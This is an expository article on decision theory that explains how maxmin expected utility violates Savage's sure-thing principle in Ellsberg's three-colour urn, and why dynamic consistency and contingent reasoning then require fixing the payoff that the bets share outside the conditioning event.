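# The sure-thing principle under maxmin expected utility, and dynamic consistency relative to a fixed act

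## Acts, sets of priors and an urn with unknown colours

The sure-thing principle is a rule of decision theory, the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, under uncertainty. Leonard Savage put it forward in a 1954 book. Suppose two investments pay exactly the same if it rains and differ only if it stays dry. Under the principle, changing the rain payment by the same amount for both should not change which investment is better. Savage included a formal version of the principle among the axioms from which he derived subjective expected utility, the theory that a rational person acts as if they assigned a single probability to each event and chose the option with the highest average value.

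Maxmin expected utility is an alternative to expected utility for people who cannot settle on one probability. Such a person uses a set of probabilities, calculates each option's expected utility under every one, and ranks the options by the lowest result. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized the rule in the 1980s. Someone who follows it can violate the sure-thing principle, and this creates a problem when information arrives partway through a decision. If their ranking of two investments depends on the amount both pay in the rain, it is unclear what that ranking implies for their choice once they learn that the day is dry. Economists have proposed several answers, which differ in the shared payment they hold fixed and therefore in how the person should revise their probabilities.

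### The urn and the language of acts

Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difficulty with bets on coloured balls. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version in which an urn holds 120 balls. Of these, 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow, but the decision maker does not know how many there are of each. The decision maker chooses among bets on the colour of a ball that will be drawn at random.

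A *state* is one full way the uncertainty might turn out. The urn has three states, since the ball can be black, red or yellow. An *event* is a set of states. The most important event below is E, "not yellow", which contains black and red. The complement of an event contains every other state, so the complement of E contains only yellow.

An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. With three states, an act can be written as a triple of payoffs in the order (black, red, yellow). The bet on red, which pays 1 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise, is (0, 1, 0). A *constant act*, such as (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), pays the same in every state. *Utility* measures how much the decision maker values an outcome. Hanany and Klibanoff let it equal the payoff, which is natural if a payoff of 1/2 means a one-in-two chance at some fixed prize.

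The *ex ante preference* is the decision maker's ranking of acts before any information arrives. f ≿ g means that f is at least as good as g, and f ≻ g means that f is strictly better. If f ≿ g and g ≿ f, the decision maker is *indifferent*, written f ∼ g. Someone who sees no reason to favour red over yellow will have (0, 1, 0) ∼ (0, 0, 1).

The *composite act* f_E h pays what f pays if E occurs and what h pays if it does not. Let f be the bet on black, (1, 0, 0), and let h be the constant act that always pays 1. Then f_E h takes its black and red payoffs from f and its yellow payoff from h, which gives (1, 0, 1), a bet that the ball is black or yellow. Replacing f with the bet on red, g = (0, 1, 0), gives g_E h = (0, 1, 1). These two composite acts differ on black and red and agree on yellow, where both pay what h pays. An act that, like h, supplies the payoffs two options share outside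 E is their *common act*. If h always pays 0 instead, the two composites are the original bets on black and red.

### What people tend to choose

Ellsberg's urn had 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow, but the same pattern of choices carries over here. Most people would rather bet on black than on red ((1, 0, 0) ≻ (0, 1, 0)), and the same people would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow" ((0, 1, 1) ≻ (1, 0, 1)). The usual explanation is that they prefer to know their chances. Black has a known chance of 1/3, while the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 2/3. "Red or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3, while the chance of "black or yellow" could be anything from 1/3 to 1. Economists call an unknown chance like this *ambiguity* and the dislike of it *ambiguity aversion*. Each choice looks reasonable, but together they violate Savage's axiom.

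Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that experiments have confirmed that the pattern is typical. People differ a good deal, though. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 subjects who each repeatedly divided a budget among three securities as prices changed. Each security paid out in only one state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in a proportion unknown to the subjects. A family of models that includes maxmin expected utility better described 42.9 percent of the subjects, while assuming that the subject attached a fixed probability to every state worked better for 44.8 percent. Aversion to the unknown probabilities was mild on average.

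### One prior or a set of priors

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states that the decision maker holds before any information arrives. Under subjective expected utility there is a single prior p, and the value of an act f is

V(f) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s and u is utility. If p puts 1/3 on each colour, the bet on red has the value 1/3. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms ranks acts in this way, for exactly one p. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, spells out the normative force of the theorem: whoever accepts the axioms ought to act as if they held one well-defined belief. That is a lot to ask of someone who knows only that red and yellow add up to 80 balls.

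Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, replaced the single prior with a set of priors, C. The value of an act is then its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the expected utility of f under p.

This is *maxmin expected utility*, or MEU, so called because the decision maker maximises a minimum. (Later work usually cites the journal version, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989.) For the urn, Hanany and Klibanoff take

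C = {(1/3, a, 2/3 − a) : a between 1/4 and 5/12}.

Every prior in C assigns black its known probability of 1/3, red a probability of a, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − a. If a = 1/4, the urn holds 30 red and 50 yellow balls, and if a = 5/12, it holds 50 red and 30 yellow.

Take the bet on red, (0, 1, 0). Under the prior with chance a of red, its expected utility is

1/3 × 0 + a × 1 + (2/3 − a) × 0 = a.

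The smallest a in the set is 1/4, so V(0, 1, 0) = 1/4. The decision maker values the bet as though the urn held 30 red balls. The bet on yellow, (0, 0, 1), has expected utility 2/3 − a, which reaches its minimum of 1/4 at a = 5/12. So the decision maker is indifferent between betting on red and betting on yellow, although the minimum is reached at a different prior for each bet.

The decision maker can also toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If either colour is drawn, there is an even chance that they bet on it, so this plan amounts to the act (0, 1/2, 1/2). Its expected utility is a/2 + (2/3 − a)/2 = 1/3, whatever a is. The plan is a *hedge*, worth 1/3 when each bet alone is worth 1/4. Under a single prior, tossing a coin to choose between two equally good bets would gain nothing.

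Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a ranking of acts has the MEU form exactly when it meets five conditions. Three are routine. The ranking is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The fourth, *uncertainty aversion*, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either, as the coin toss was. The fifth, *certainty independence*, requires that mixing two acts, in the same proportion, with the same constant act leave their ranking unchanged. A constant act has the same outcome in every state, so mixing with it provides no hedge. The older independence axiom, which goes with a single prior, covers mixtures with any act, and it fails in the urn example. The bets on red and yellow are equally good, but mixing each half and half with the bet on yellow gives (0, 1/2, 1/2), worth 1/3,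 and the bet on yellow itself, worth 1/4.

In the theorem, C is closed and convex. Closed means that C includes its boundary, so every act has a worst prior in C. Convex means that any average of two priors in C is also in C. Adding such averages to a set of priors never lowers the minimum, because the expected utility of an act under an average of two priors lies between its expected utilities under the two. Unless the decision maker is indifferent among all acts, their preferences determine C uniquely.

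The interpretation of C is less settled. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the decision maker has too little information to form one prior, considers a set of them possible and, disliking uncertainty, evaluates each act by the worst of them. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, object that nothing in the model supports reading C as a set of beliefs, because the model does not include the decision maker's information. The urn example supports this objection. The decision maker's information allows any number of red balls from 0 to 80, and so any a from 0 to 2/3, but C runs only from 1/4 to 5/12. Someone who used the whole range would value the bet on red at zero, as if sure that the urn held no red balls.

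Gajdos and colleagues therefore distinguish the set given by the information from the set the decision maker uses to choose. In the most specific form of their model, the second set is the first shrunk towards its centre, by an amount that depends on how much the person dislikes imprecise information. The urn's C has this form. The centre of the full range is the even split, a = 1/3. With a weight of 3/4 on that centre and 1/4 on the full range, the lower end is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/4 and the upper end is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. With no weight on the full range, the decision maker would maximise ordinary expected utility.

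So a wide C can come from poor information, a cautious temperament, or both, and choices among bets on a single urn do not show which. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) emphasised caution, writing that many people act conservatively "without actually expecting the worst", treating the worst outcomes as somewhat more likely than their best estimates would imply. That fits someone whose best estimate for red is 1/3 and who bets as if it were 1/4. This C is moderately cautious, though probably more so than average. Whenever red and yellow pay differently, the minimum puts 5/12 on the colour that pays less, which is 5/8 of the 2/3 that the two colours share. Among the subjects whom Dembo and colleagues studied, the best-fitting value of that share clustered just above 1/2, and a share of exactly 1/2 means no ambiguity aversion.

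### Learning that the ball is not yellow

Hanany and Klibanoff add a stage to the problem. After the draw, but before making a final choice between black and red, the decision maker learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, E has occurred.

*Bayes' rule* is the standard way to update a single prior on learning E. If p(E) is above zero, the new probability of each state in E is its old probability divided by p(E), and every state outside E gets probability zero. For example, the prior with a = 1/4 gives E a probability of 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12. After updating, black has probability (1/3)/(7/12) = 4/7, red has (1/4)/(7/12) = 3/7, and yellow has 0. The odds of black against red are 4 to 3 both before and after the update, as they should be with 40 black balls and 30 red. The rule applies to every prior in C, because each gives E a probability of at least 7/12.

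The *conditional preference* given E, written ≿_E, is the decision maker's ranking of acts after learning that E has occurred. For example, if E is the event that the ball is not yellow, (1, 0, 0) ≻_E (0, 1, 0) means that the decision maker prefers the bet on black to the bet on red after learning E. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) starts from a family of such rankings, one for each event, with the ex ante preference as the ranking for the event that contains every state. The definitions don't require these rankings to agree with one another, so connecting the conditional preferences to the ex ante one requires further axioms.

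A decision maker with one prior p responds to news by applying Bayes' rule to p and then maximising expected utility as before. With a set of priors, the decision maker must also choose which priors to update. Cheng describes updating as a procedure of up to two steps, in which the decision maker first discards any priors that the news has made implausible and then applies Bayes' rule to each one that remains.

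## Why the sure-thing principle fails when the worst prior decides

Savage (1972), in the second edition of his 1954 book *Foundations of Statistics*, introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property. The businessman believes that the result of the next presidential election will affect how attractive the purchase is. He concludes that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate was going to win, and likewise for the Democratic candidate, so he decides to buy even though he does not know who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily, except possibly the assumption that a person can put all acts in a consistent order.

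He then stated the principle more formally. If a person would not prefer f to g knowing that E had occurred, and would not prefer f to g knowing that it had not, then they do not prefer f to g now. If they also consider E possible and would definitely prefer g to f knowing that E had occurred, then they definitely prefer g to f now.

Savage did not adopt the sure-thing principle as an axiom. Its wording depends on what a person would prefer if they *knew* something, and his theory had no terms for knowledge, only for states, outcomes and a ranking of acts. Adding such terms would have required new axioms, so he kept the principle as an informal idea that could suggest axioms.

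### From the principle to P2

For his axiom, Savage had to define "f is better than g, given E" using only the ranking of acts. He reasoned that the outcomes of f and g outside E should not matter. One can therefore change both acts so that they have the same outcomes outside E, and compare the changed acts using the ranking held before any information arrives. In the notation of composite acts, f is better than g given E if f_E h ≻ g_E h.

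The definition works only if the answer is the same for every common act h, and Savage's second postulate, *P2*, guarantees this. For all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E,

f_E h ≿ g_E h if and only if f_E h′ ≿ g_E h′.

Ellsberg restated P2 as a rule about payoff tables with a row for each act and a column for each event. If two acts have the same payoff in some column, changing that shared payoff must not affect the choice between them. In the three-colour urn, the shared column is yellow. Under P2, anyone who prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) must also prefer (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), but most people don't. This urn tests P2 directly, whereas the usual choices in Ellsberg's two-urn example conflict with P2 and the ordering axiom taken together.

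### P2 as a form of dominance

The businessman's story does not seem to fit P2 very well. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that he compares only two acts, buying and not buying, whereas P2 connects four. They think it better illustrates dominance, the rule that an act which is better in every case is better overall.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, show that there is less of a gap here than there appears to be, because P2 is equivalent to a dominance rule. They call the rule *D2*. With only two cases, E and its complement D, it reads as follows:

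if f_E h ≿ g_E h and f_D h ≿ g_D h, then f ≿ g,

and if either of the first two preferences is strict, then f ≻ g. The comparison of f_E h with g_E h isolates the case E, since the two acts differ only there. D2 is the businessman's argument with one change. In place of "if he knew that the Republican would win", it has a comparison between two acts that differ only if the Republican wins. (Baccelli and Hartmann state D2 for any finite number of cases, but the version with two is just as strong.)

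The proof uses the freedom to change h. Assume P2, and suppose that f_E h ≿ g_E h and f_D h ≿ g_D h.

1. In the first comparison, replace h with f. Since f_E f is simply f, this gives f ≿ g_E f.
2. In the second comparison, replace h with g. This gives f_D g ≿ g.
3. The acts g_E f and f_D g are the same act, because both pay as g does on E and as f does on D. So f ≿ g_E f ≿ g, and by transitivity f ≿ g.

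For the other direction, assume D2 and suppose that f_E h ≿ g_E h. We compare f_E h′ with g_E h′ on E and on D separately, using h as the common act. On E, this means comparing f_E h with g_E h, and f_E h ≿ g_E h by assumption. On D, the two acts are identical because both equal h′ there. D2 then implies f_E h′ ≿ g_E h′, so P2 holds.

Savage proved the first direction, and Baccelli and Hartmann regard the whole equivalence as common knowledge in the field. They note that the dominance form, D2, is more attractive as a standard of rationality, while P2 is easier to test. Someone who ranks all acts transitively cannot accept D2 and reject P2, so a defender of MEU also has to give up a version of the businessman's reasoning.

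In the urn, "black or yellow" is the act (1, 0, 1) and "red or yellow" is (0, 1, 1). If the common act pays 0, then in the case "not yellow" the two acts become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and most people prefer black. In the case "yellow", both acts become (0, 0, 1), so people are indifferent between them. D2 then implies that "black or yellow" is strictly better, but most people choose "red or yellow".

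### Why the common act drops out under a single prior

Under subjective expected utility, the value of a composite act is the sum of two parts, one for E and one for its complement:

V(f_E h) = the sum over states in E of p(s) × u(f(s)), plus the sum over states outside E of p(s) × u(h(s)).

The value of g_E h has exactly the same second part. Subtract one value from the other and that part cancels, which leaves

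V(f_E h) − V(g_E h) = the sum over states in E of p(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))].

The right side does not depend on h, so P2 holds. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) gives the same derivation for financial losses and adds the condition that the values be finite, since an infinite term cannot be subtracted away.

Suppose a decision maker with a single prior gives red probability a, and both bets pay an extra t if the ball is yellow. Betting on black is worth 1/3 − a more than betting on red, whatever t is. If they think red is less likely than black, they bet on black at every t.

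### Why it stays under a set of priors

Under MEU, the value of the composite act is

V(f_E h) = the minimum, over all p in C, of [the sum over states in E of p(s) × u(f(s)), plus the sum over states outside E of p(s) × u(h(s))].

Maxmin expected utility evaluates an act by the prior that minimizes the sum of its two parts, the expected utility from states in E and from states outside E. That prior need not minimize either part. A different h can change which prior is worst. The new prior may give different probabilities to the states in E, where f and g differ, so h can affect the comparison even though both acts share it.

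The urn is an example of this. With a payoff of t on yellow, the bet on black is (1, 0, t) and the bet on red is (0, 1, t). The chance of red, a, runs from 1/4 to 5/12, and the chance of yellow is the remaining 2/3 − a.

The expected utility of the bet on black is 1/3 + t(2/3 − a). If t is positive, the worst prior is the one with the fewest yellow balls, a = 5/12, and the bet is worth

1/3 + t/4.

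The expected utility of the bet on red is a + t(2/3 − a). As long as t is below 1, red pays more than yellow, so the worst prior is the one with the fewest red balls, a = 1/4. The bet is worth

1/4 + 5t/12.

At t = 0 these are the original bets, and the bet on black is worth 1/3 while the bet on red is worth 1/4. At t = 1 they are bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", worth 7/12 and 2/3. Raising t adds more to the bet on red, because the decision maker evaluates that bet as if the urn held 50 yellow balls and the bet on black as if it held 30. The values are equal when 1/3 + t/4 = 1/4 + 5t/12, which gives t = 1/2 and a value of 11/24, so the decision maker prefers black when t is below 1/2 and red when it is above.

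When t is outside the range from 0 to 1, both bets have the same worst prior. If t is negative, so that yellow brings a loss, that prior is a = 1/4. The decision maker then compares the bets as if there were 30 red balls and 40 black ones, and the bet on black is worth 1/12 more, however large the loss. If t is above 1, the worst prior is a = 5/12, which corresponds to 50 red balls and 40 black ones, and the bet on red is worth 1/12 more. In each of these regions the decision maker behaves like an expected utility maximiser with one prior, so the common payoff cancels. Between 0 and 1 the two bets have different worst priors, and the preference switches from black to red as t rises.

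### The switch as a hedge

The reason is the same one that made the coin toss between red and yellow attractive. Red and yellow balls total 80, so when there are fewer red balls there are more yellow ones, and a payoff on yellow is worth most when the bet on red is worth least. At t = 1, the act pays 1 on all 80 balls, so its value doesn't depend on how many of them are red.

The payoff on yellow adds uncertainty to the bet on black, which had a known chance of 1/3 and so no uncertainty to offset. Under the priors in C, the chance of "black or yellow" could be anything from 7/12 to 3/4. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) describes the general cause in similar terms, as interactions between events. Here, the value of a payoff on yellow depends on what the act pays on red. The ambiguity-averse subjects of Dembo and colleagues used the same interaction when they evened out their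 payoffs across the two states with unknown probabilities.

Ordinary caution is not enough to produce the switch. As Ellsberg observed, someone who judged each bet by its worst *payoff* would be indifferent in both choices, because all four bets pay nothing on some colour. He also considered a person who tries to minimize their greatest regret, where regret is the gap between what an act pays and the most that any available act would have paid in the same state. A shared payoff causes no regret, however big it is, so this person cannot violate P2, but they do violate the ordering axiom. The switch requires a rule that evaluates the act as a whole, using weights that depend on its payoffs. Ellsberg noticed that his own rule, a weighted average of the best-estimate and the worst expected utility, works this way. The implied weights look like probabilities, but they differ from act to act, so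 an observer cannot recover one set of probabilities from the choices.

### What survives

MEU preferences respect statewise dominance. If f does at least as well as g in every state, its expected utility is at least as high under every prior, so its minimum expected utility is also at least as high. A decision maker with these preferences therefore never strictly prefers g to f.

One weakness of MEU, which Baccelli and Hartmann mention in a note, is that it does not always respect *strict* dominance, which requires strictly preferring an act that is never worse and sometimes better. Someone who used the whole range for red would value the bet on red at zero, the same as no bet, although the bet can win and cannot lose. This does not happen with the narrower C, because every prior in it gives every colour a chance of at least 1/4.

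Maxmin expected utility satisfies state-by-state dominance even though it violates D2, which is also a dominance rule. Knowing the state means knowing the payoffs, whereas a case in D2 can leave them uncertain. If the case is "not yellow", for example, the ball may still be black or red.

Baccelli and Hartmann show that P2 is equivalent to two weaker axioms together. The first, A1, is P2 restricted to acts that pay a single outcome throughout E. It holds with the urn's C, since replacing a payoff on E with a higher one is an improvement for every h. The second, A2, applies when one act is better on part of E and the other is better on another part. It requires that the choice between them not depend on what both acts pay outside E. The bets on black and red conflict in this way, and the urn decision maker's preferences between them violate A2.

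P2 also holds for any two acts that all the priors rank the same way on E. Under each prior, the difference in expected utility between f_E h and g_E h does not depend on h, as in the cancellation above. If f has the higher expected utility on E under every prior in C, then f_E h has a higher expected utility than g_E h under every prior, and hence a higher minimum, for every h. The bets on black and red do not meet this condition, because the difference 1/3 − a is positive at one end of C and negative at the other. If the bet on red paid only 3/4, the difference would be 1/3 − 3a/4, which is at least 1/48 throughout C, so no common payoff on yellow could reverse the preference for black.

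Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, build a theory on this contrast by giving the decision maker two rankings. The first, which they call objectively rational, covers only choices that the person could convince others are right. Under their axioms, it ranks f at least as high as g when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior. It satisfies the full independence axiom but leaves many pairs of acts unranked. The second ranking is complete, follows the maxmin rule, and represents choices that nobody could convince the person are wrong. Gilboa and colleagues do not think it should satisfy independence, because a mixture can be a hedge, as in the coin toss between red and yellow. The first ranking also supports one of the rules for updating a set of priors.

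Adding a constant act to both bets does not change their ranking. If we add 1 to the payoff on every colour, the bets on black and red become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), which are worth 4/3 and 5/4. Both values rise by 1, so black still ranks above red. Adding 1 on yellow alone puts red ahead. Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence axiom allows for this difference because, as *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) explains, mixing with a constant act preserves the pattern of variation in the payoffs.

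### Allais's gambles

People also violate P2 when they know all the probabilities. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Savage described it as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets and the following prizes, in units of $100,000.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Gamble 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
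| Gamble 4 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they don't think a chance of the larger prize makes up for even a small risk of ending up with nothing. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since the chances of winning are nearly equal and Gamble 4's prize is five times as large. Within each pair, both gambles have the same payoff in the last column, and the two pairs differ only in whether that payoff is 5 or 0. By P2, this difference should not change which gamble people prefer.

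A set of priors does not explain this pattern, although it looks like the urn with yellow as the last column. The decision maker knows that each ticket has one chance in a hundred, so every prior in C assigns the same probabilities and the minimum over C is ordinary expected utility. An MEU decision maker who prefers Gamble 1 must therefore prefer Gamble 3. Pawitan and Lee note that with known probabilities, P2 amounts to the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. MEU satisfies that axiom for gambles of this kind. Explaining Allais's pattern requires some other departure from expected utility, usually an attraction to certainty.

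The two patterns may still have a common source. Dean and Ortoleva (2012), in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, extend the idea of hedging to lotteries with known odds and derive both patterns from one axiom. Their models generalise MEU, which can be seen as the case in which hedging matters only for unknown odds.

Savage reacted differently to the two examples. He first chose Gambles 1 and 4, then looked at the table, reasoned that the last column could not matter, and changed his mind about Gambles 3 and 4, writing that "I have corrected an error". Ellsberg later tried his own examples on people who had been committed to the axioms. He reported that some of them, including Savage when last tested, still wished to violate the sure-thing principle after thinking it over.

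### Preference given an event

Without P2, Savage's definition of preference given an event no longer works. To find which of two acts is better given E, he makes them agree outside E and compares the results. He needs P2 so that the ranking does not depend on how they are made to agree. In the urn example it does depend on this, because black is better given "not yellow" if both bets pay 0 on yellow, and red is better if both pay 1. The ex ante ranking therefore does not determine a single preference for a person who then learns that the ball is not yellow. Cheng concludes that axioms linking choices before and after information have to specify the act under which they hold.

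## Dynamic consistency and contingent reasoning without a fixed act

Before the draw, the urn decision maker would plan to bet on black if both bets pay 0 on yellow and on red if both pay 1. Once they know that the ball is not yellow, they can no longer win anything on yellow, so in both cases they choose between betting on 40 black balls and betting on an unknown number of red ones. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that someone who treats this choice as the entire problem must pick the same colour in both cases, and so must drop one of the two plans.

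### Consequentialism

*Consequentialism* requires conditional preference to depend only on the ex ante preference, the event and the outcomes that can still occur. Cheng states it in two parts. First, after an event E has occurred, an act's payoffs outside E do not affect its rank. Second, the ex ante preference and E together determine the whole conditional preference, so it cannot vary with, say, the other acts on offer.

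Siniscalchi's *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) describes the same idea with decision trees, diagrams that show choices and news in the order they occur. A consequentialist ranks two actions the same way in every tree that offers both, regardless of which options they rejected earlier or which events could have happened but didn't.

Using the symbol ≿_E already assumes this, because its only index is an event. If a person's ranking after the news could depend on what yellow would have paid, the symbol would need an index for that payoff too.

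### The two axioms

Savage tried to derive the preference given E from the ex ante ranking. One can also start with both rankings and ask how they should be related. Economists usually call this relation dynamic consistency and take it to run in both directions. Cheng gives each direction its own name.

*Contingent reasoning* (CR): for all acts f and h and every outcome x, if f ∼_E x, then f_E h ∼ x_E h.

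*Dynamic consistency* (DC): for all acts f and h and every outcome x, if f_E h ∼ x_E h, then f ∼_E x.

Here x_E h gives x throughout E and whatever h gives elsewhere. If f ∼_E x, the sure outcome x is as good as f once E is known, and x is called the *conditional certainty equivalent* of f.

CR has the form of the businessman's argument. If E occurs, the person finds f as good as x, and if E does not occur, they get the same thing either way, so they should be indifferent in advance. Under DC, if they are indifferent in advance, they should still be indifferent after learning E, because the two composite acts differ only on E. Both axioms sound reasonable, but they cause trouble for maxmin expected utility because they must hold for all acts f and h.

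### How they bring back P2

Suppose that f_E h ∼ x_E h for some common act h.

1. By DC, f ∼_E x.
2. By CR, f_E h′ ∼ x_E h′ for any other common act h′.

So if the indifference holds for one common act, it holds for all of them, which is P2 for comparisons between an act and a constant outcome on E. The proof needs consequentialism to get from step 1 to step 2. DC gives f ∼_E x in a problem where the common act on the complement is h, and CR then uses it in a problem where the common act is h′. If the conditional preference could differ between those problems, step 2 would not follow.

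The argument extends to full P2, and CR is enough for that if every act has a conditional certainty equivalent. Let x and y be the conditional certainty equivalents of f and g. By CR, f_E h ∼ x_E h and g_E h ∼ y_E h, so f_E h ≽ g_E h exactly when x_E h ≽ y_E h. When every prior in C gives E a positive probability, a better outcome on E always raises the value of the act, so the ranking of x_E h and y_E h depends only on which of x and y is better, whatever h is.

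DC alone is just as demanding. For every common act h, there is normally some x that makes x_E h as good as f_E h. If this x varies with h, DC implies that the person is indifferent, given E, between all of its values.

### Each axiom fails in the urn

Let E be "not yellow" and f the bet on black. When yellow pays 0, f is (1, 0, 0), worth 1/3. The act (4/7, 4/7, 0) is also worth 1/3, because its worst prior gives E a probability of 7/12. When yellow pays 1, the bet becomes (1, 0, 1), worth 7/12. The act (4/9, 4/9, 1) is also worth 7/12, because its worst prior gives E a probability of 3/4, and 3/4 × 4/9 + 1/4 = 7/12.

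Under DC, the first pair implies black ∼_E 4/7 and the second implies black ∼_E 4/9. A decision maker who knows that the ball is not yellow would therefore be indifferent between 4/7 for sure and 4/9 for sure, which is impossible for anyone who prefers more money to less.

For CR, let x be the value of the bet on black to the decision maker given "not yellow". The axiom requires both (1, 0, 0) ∼ (x, x, 0), which holds only if x = 4/7, and (1, 0, 1) ∼ (x, x, 1), which holds only if x = 4/9. Neither argument uses an updating rule, so with this C both axioms fail however the priors are revised.

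### The value of a bet for each payoff on yellow

The two values of x are part of a longer schedule. Let yellow pay t, and find the x for which (x, x, t) is as good as the bet. Under the prior with chance a of red, the expected utility of (x, x, t) is

x(1/3 + a) + t(2/3 − a).

If x is above t, yellow is the worse outcome, so the worst prior is a = 1/4 and the act is worth 7x/12 + 5t/12. If x is below t, the worst prior is a = 5/12 and the act is worth 3x/4 + t/4.

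Take the bet on black with t at least 0, worth 1/3 + t/4. While x is above t,

7x/12 + 5t/12 = 1/3 + t/4, which gives x = (4 − 2t)/7.

This x is greater than t when t < 4/9. When t ≥ 4/9, the worst prior for both acts is a = 5/12, so the term t/4 cancels and x stays at 4/9.

The bet on red is worth 1/4 + 5t/12 for t up to 1. While x is above t, both acts have the worst prior a = 1/4, the term 5t/12 cancels, and x = 3/7. This lasts until t = 3/7. Beyond that point,

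3x/4 + t/4 = 1/4 + 5t/12, which gives x = 1/3 + 2t/9.

At t = 1, x reaches 5/9. For larger t, the worst prior for the bet on red is also a = 5/12, and x stays at 5/9.

| Payoff on yellow (t) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x for the bet on black | 4/7 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| x for the bet on red | 3/7 | 3/7 | 4/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 |

The value of black falls as t rises because the increase helps the sure payment more than the bet. For t between 0 and 4/9, the decision maker evaluates (x, x, t) as if the urn held 50 yellow balls and (1, 0, t) as if it held 30, so x must fall to keep the two acts equal. For red, a rise in t helps the bet more than the sure payment, so x must rise. The values of black and red cross at t = 1/2, where the decision maker's preference between the composite bets switches from black to red.

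The extreme values are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives at the two ends of C. They are 4/7 for black and 3/7 for red with 30 red balls, and 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red with 50. The bet and the sure payment that matches it can have different worst priors only when t is between 0 and 1. If a person had a single prior that gave each colour a chance of 1/3, x would be 1/2 for both bets at every t.

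Since x varies with t, no single conditional value of either bet can satisfy CR or DC for every common act, so Cheng specifies the act in each axiom. The choice of act affects behaviour. After hearing "not yellow", someone who matches their conditional values to the comparisons with yellow at 0 will bet on black, since 4/7 exceeds 3/7, while someone who uses the comparisons with yellow at 1 will bet on red.

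### The general theorems

The urn is one case of a wider result. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) derived expected utility and Bayes' rule together from axioms on conditional preferences, and gave the first explicit proof of how they relate to dynamic consistency when probabilities are not given. As *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) describes this framework, consequentialism means that the complement of E is null given E, so payoffs there no longer affect the ranking. Dynamic consistency covers both steps that Cheng separates. It requires that, for any f and g that agree outside E, f ≿_E g implies f ≿ g, and f ≻_E g implies f ≻ g.

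The strict clause gives the converse. Suppose f_E h ≿ g_E h. If g were strictly better than f given E, the axiom would make g_E h strictly better than f_E h, contrary to the assumption. Since the conditional ranking is complete, f ≿_E g. Applying the axiom again with another common act h′ gives f_E h′ ≿ g_E h′, as P2 requires.

With P2 restored, Savage's other axioms yield expected utility with a single prior p, and Bayes' rule follows. Before any news, the comparison of f_E h with g_E h depends only on the sum over E of p(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))]. Dividing every p(s) by p(E) does not change the sign of this sum, so expected utility with the probabilities p(s)/p(E) represents the conditional ranking. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, review a version in which the person receives a signal instead of learning an event. If the person maximises expected utility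 before and after the signal, they are dynamically consistent exactly when they apply Bayes' rule to some belief about how the signals arise. Noor and Yang call this the standard justification for Bayesian updating in economics.

The theorem requires these two axioms to hold at every event, and it requires rankings to be complete and transitive. It also assumes *reduction*, which means that a person judges a plan only by the act it amounts to. For example, the plan "if the ball is not yellow, bet on black", with yellow paying 1, is judged as the act (1, 0, 1).

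Siniscalchi proves an equivalence that does not involve expected utility. Conditional preferences are dynamically consistent with the ex ante ranking exactly when that ranking satisfies P2 and the conditional preferences come from it by Savage's definition. The person learns events in one fixed sequence, and P2 has to hold only for those events. Siniscalchi regards the result as a folk theorem that goes back to Savage, and infers that inconsistency is normal when people are averse to ambiguity.

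It can also arise when people know all the probabilities. In Allais's gambles, if the person learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven, Gambles 1 and 3 both pay 5 for certain, while Gambles 2 and 4 both offer ten chances in eleven of winning 25. Someone who preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 can then act on both preferences only by treating identical choices differently.

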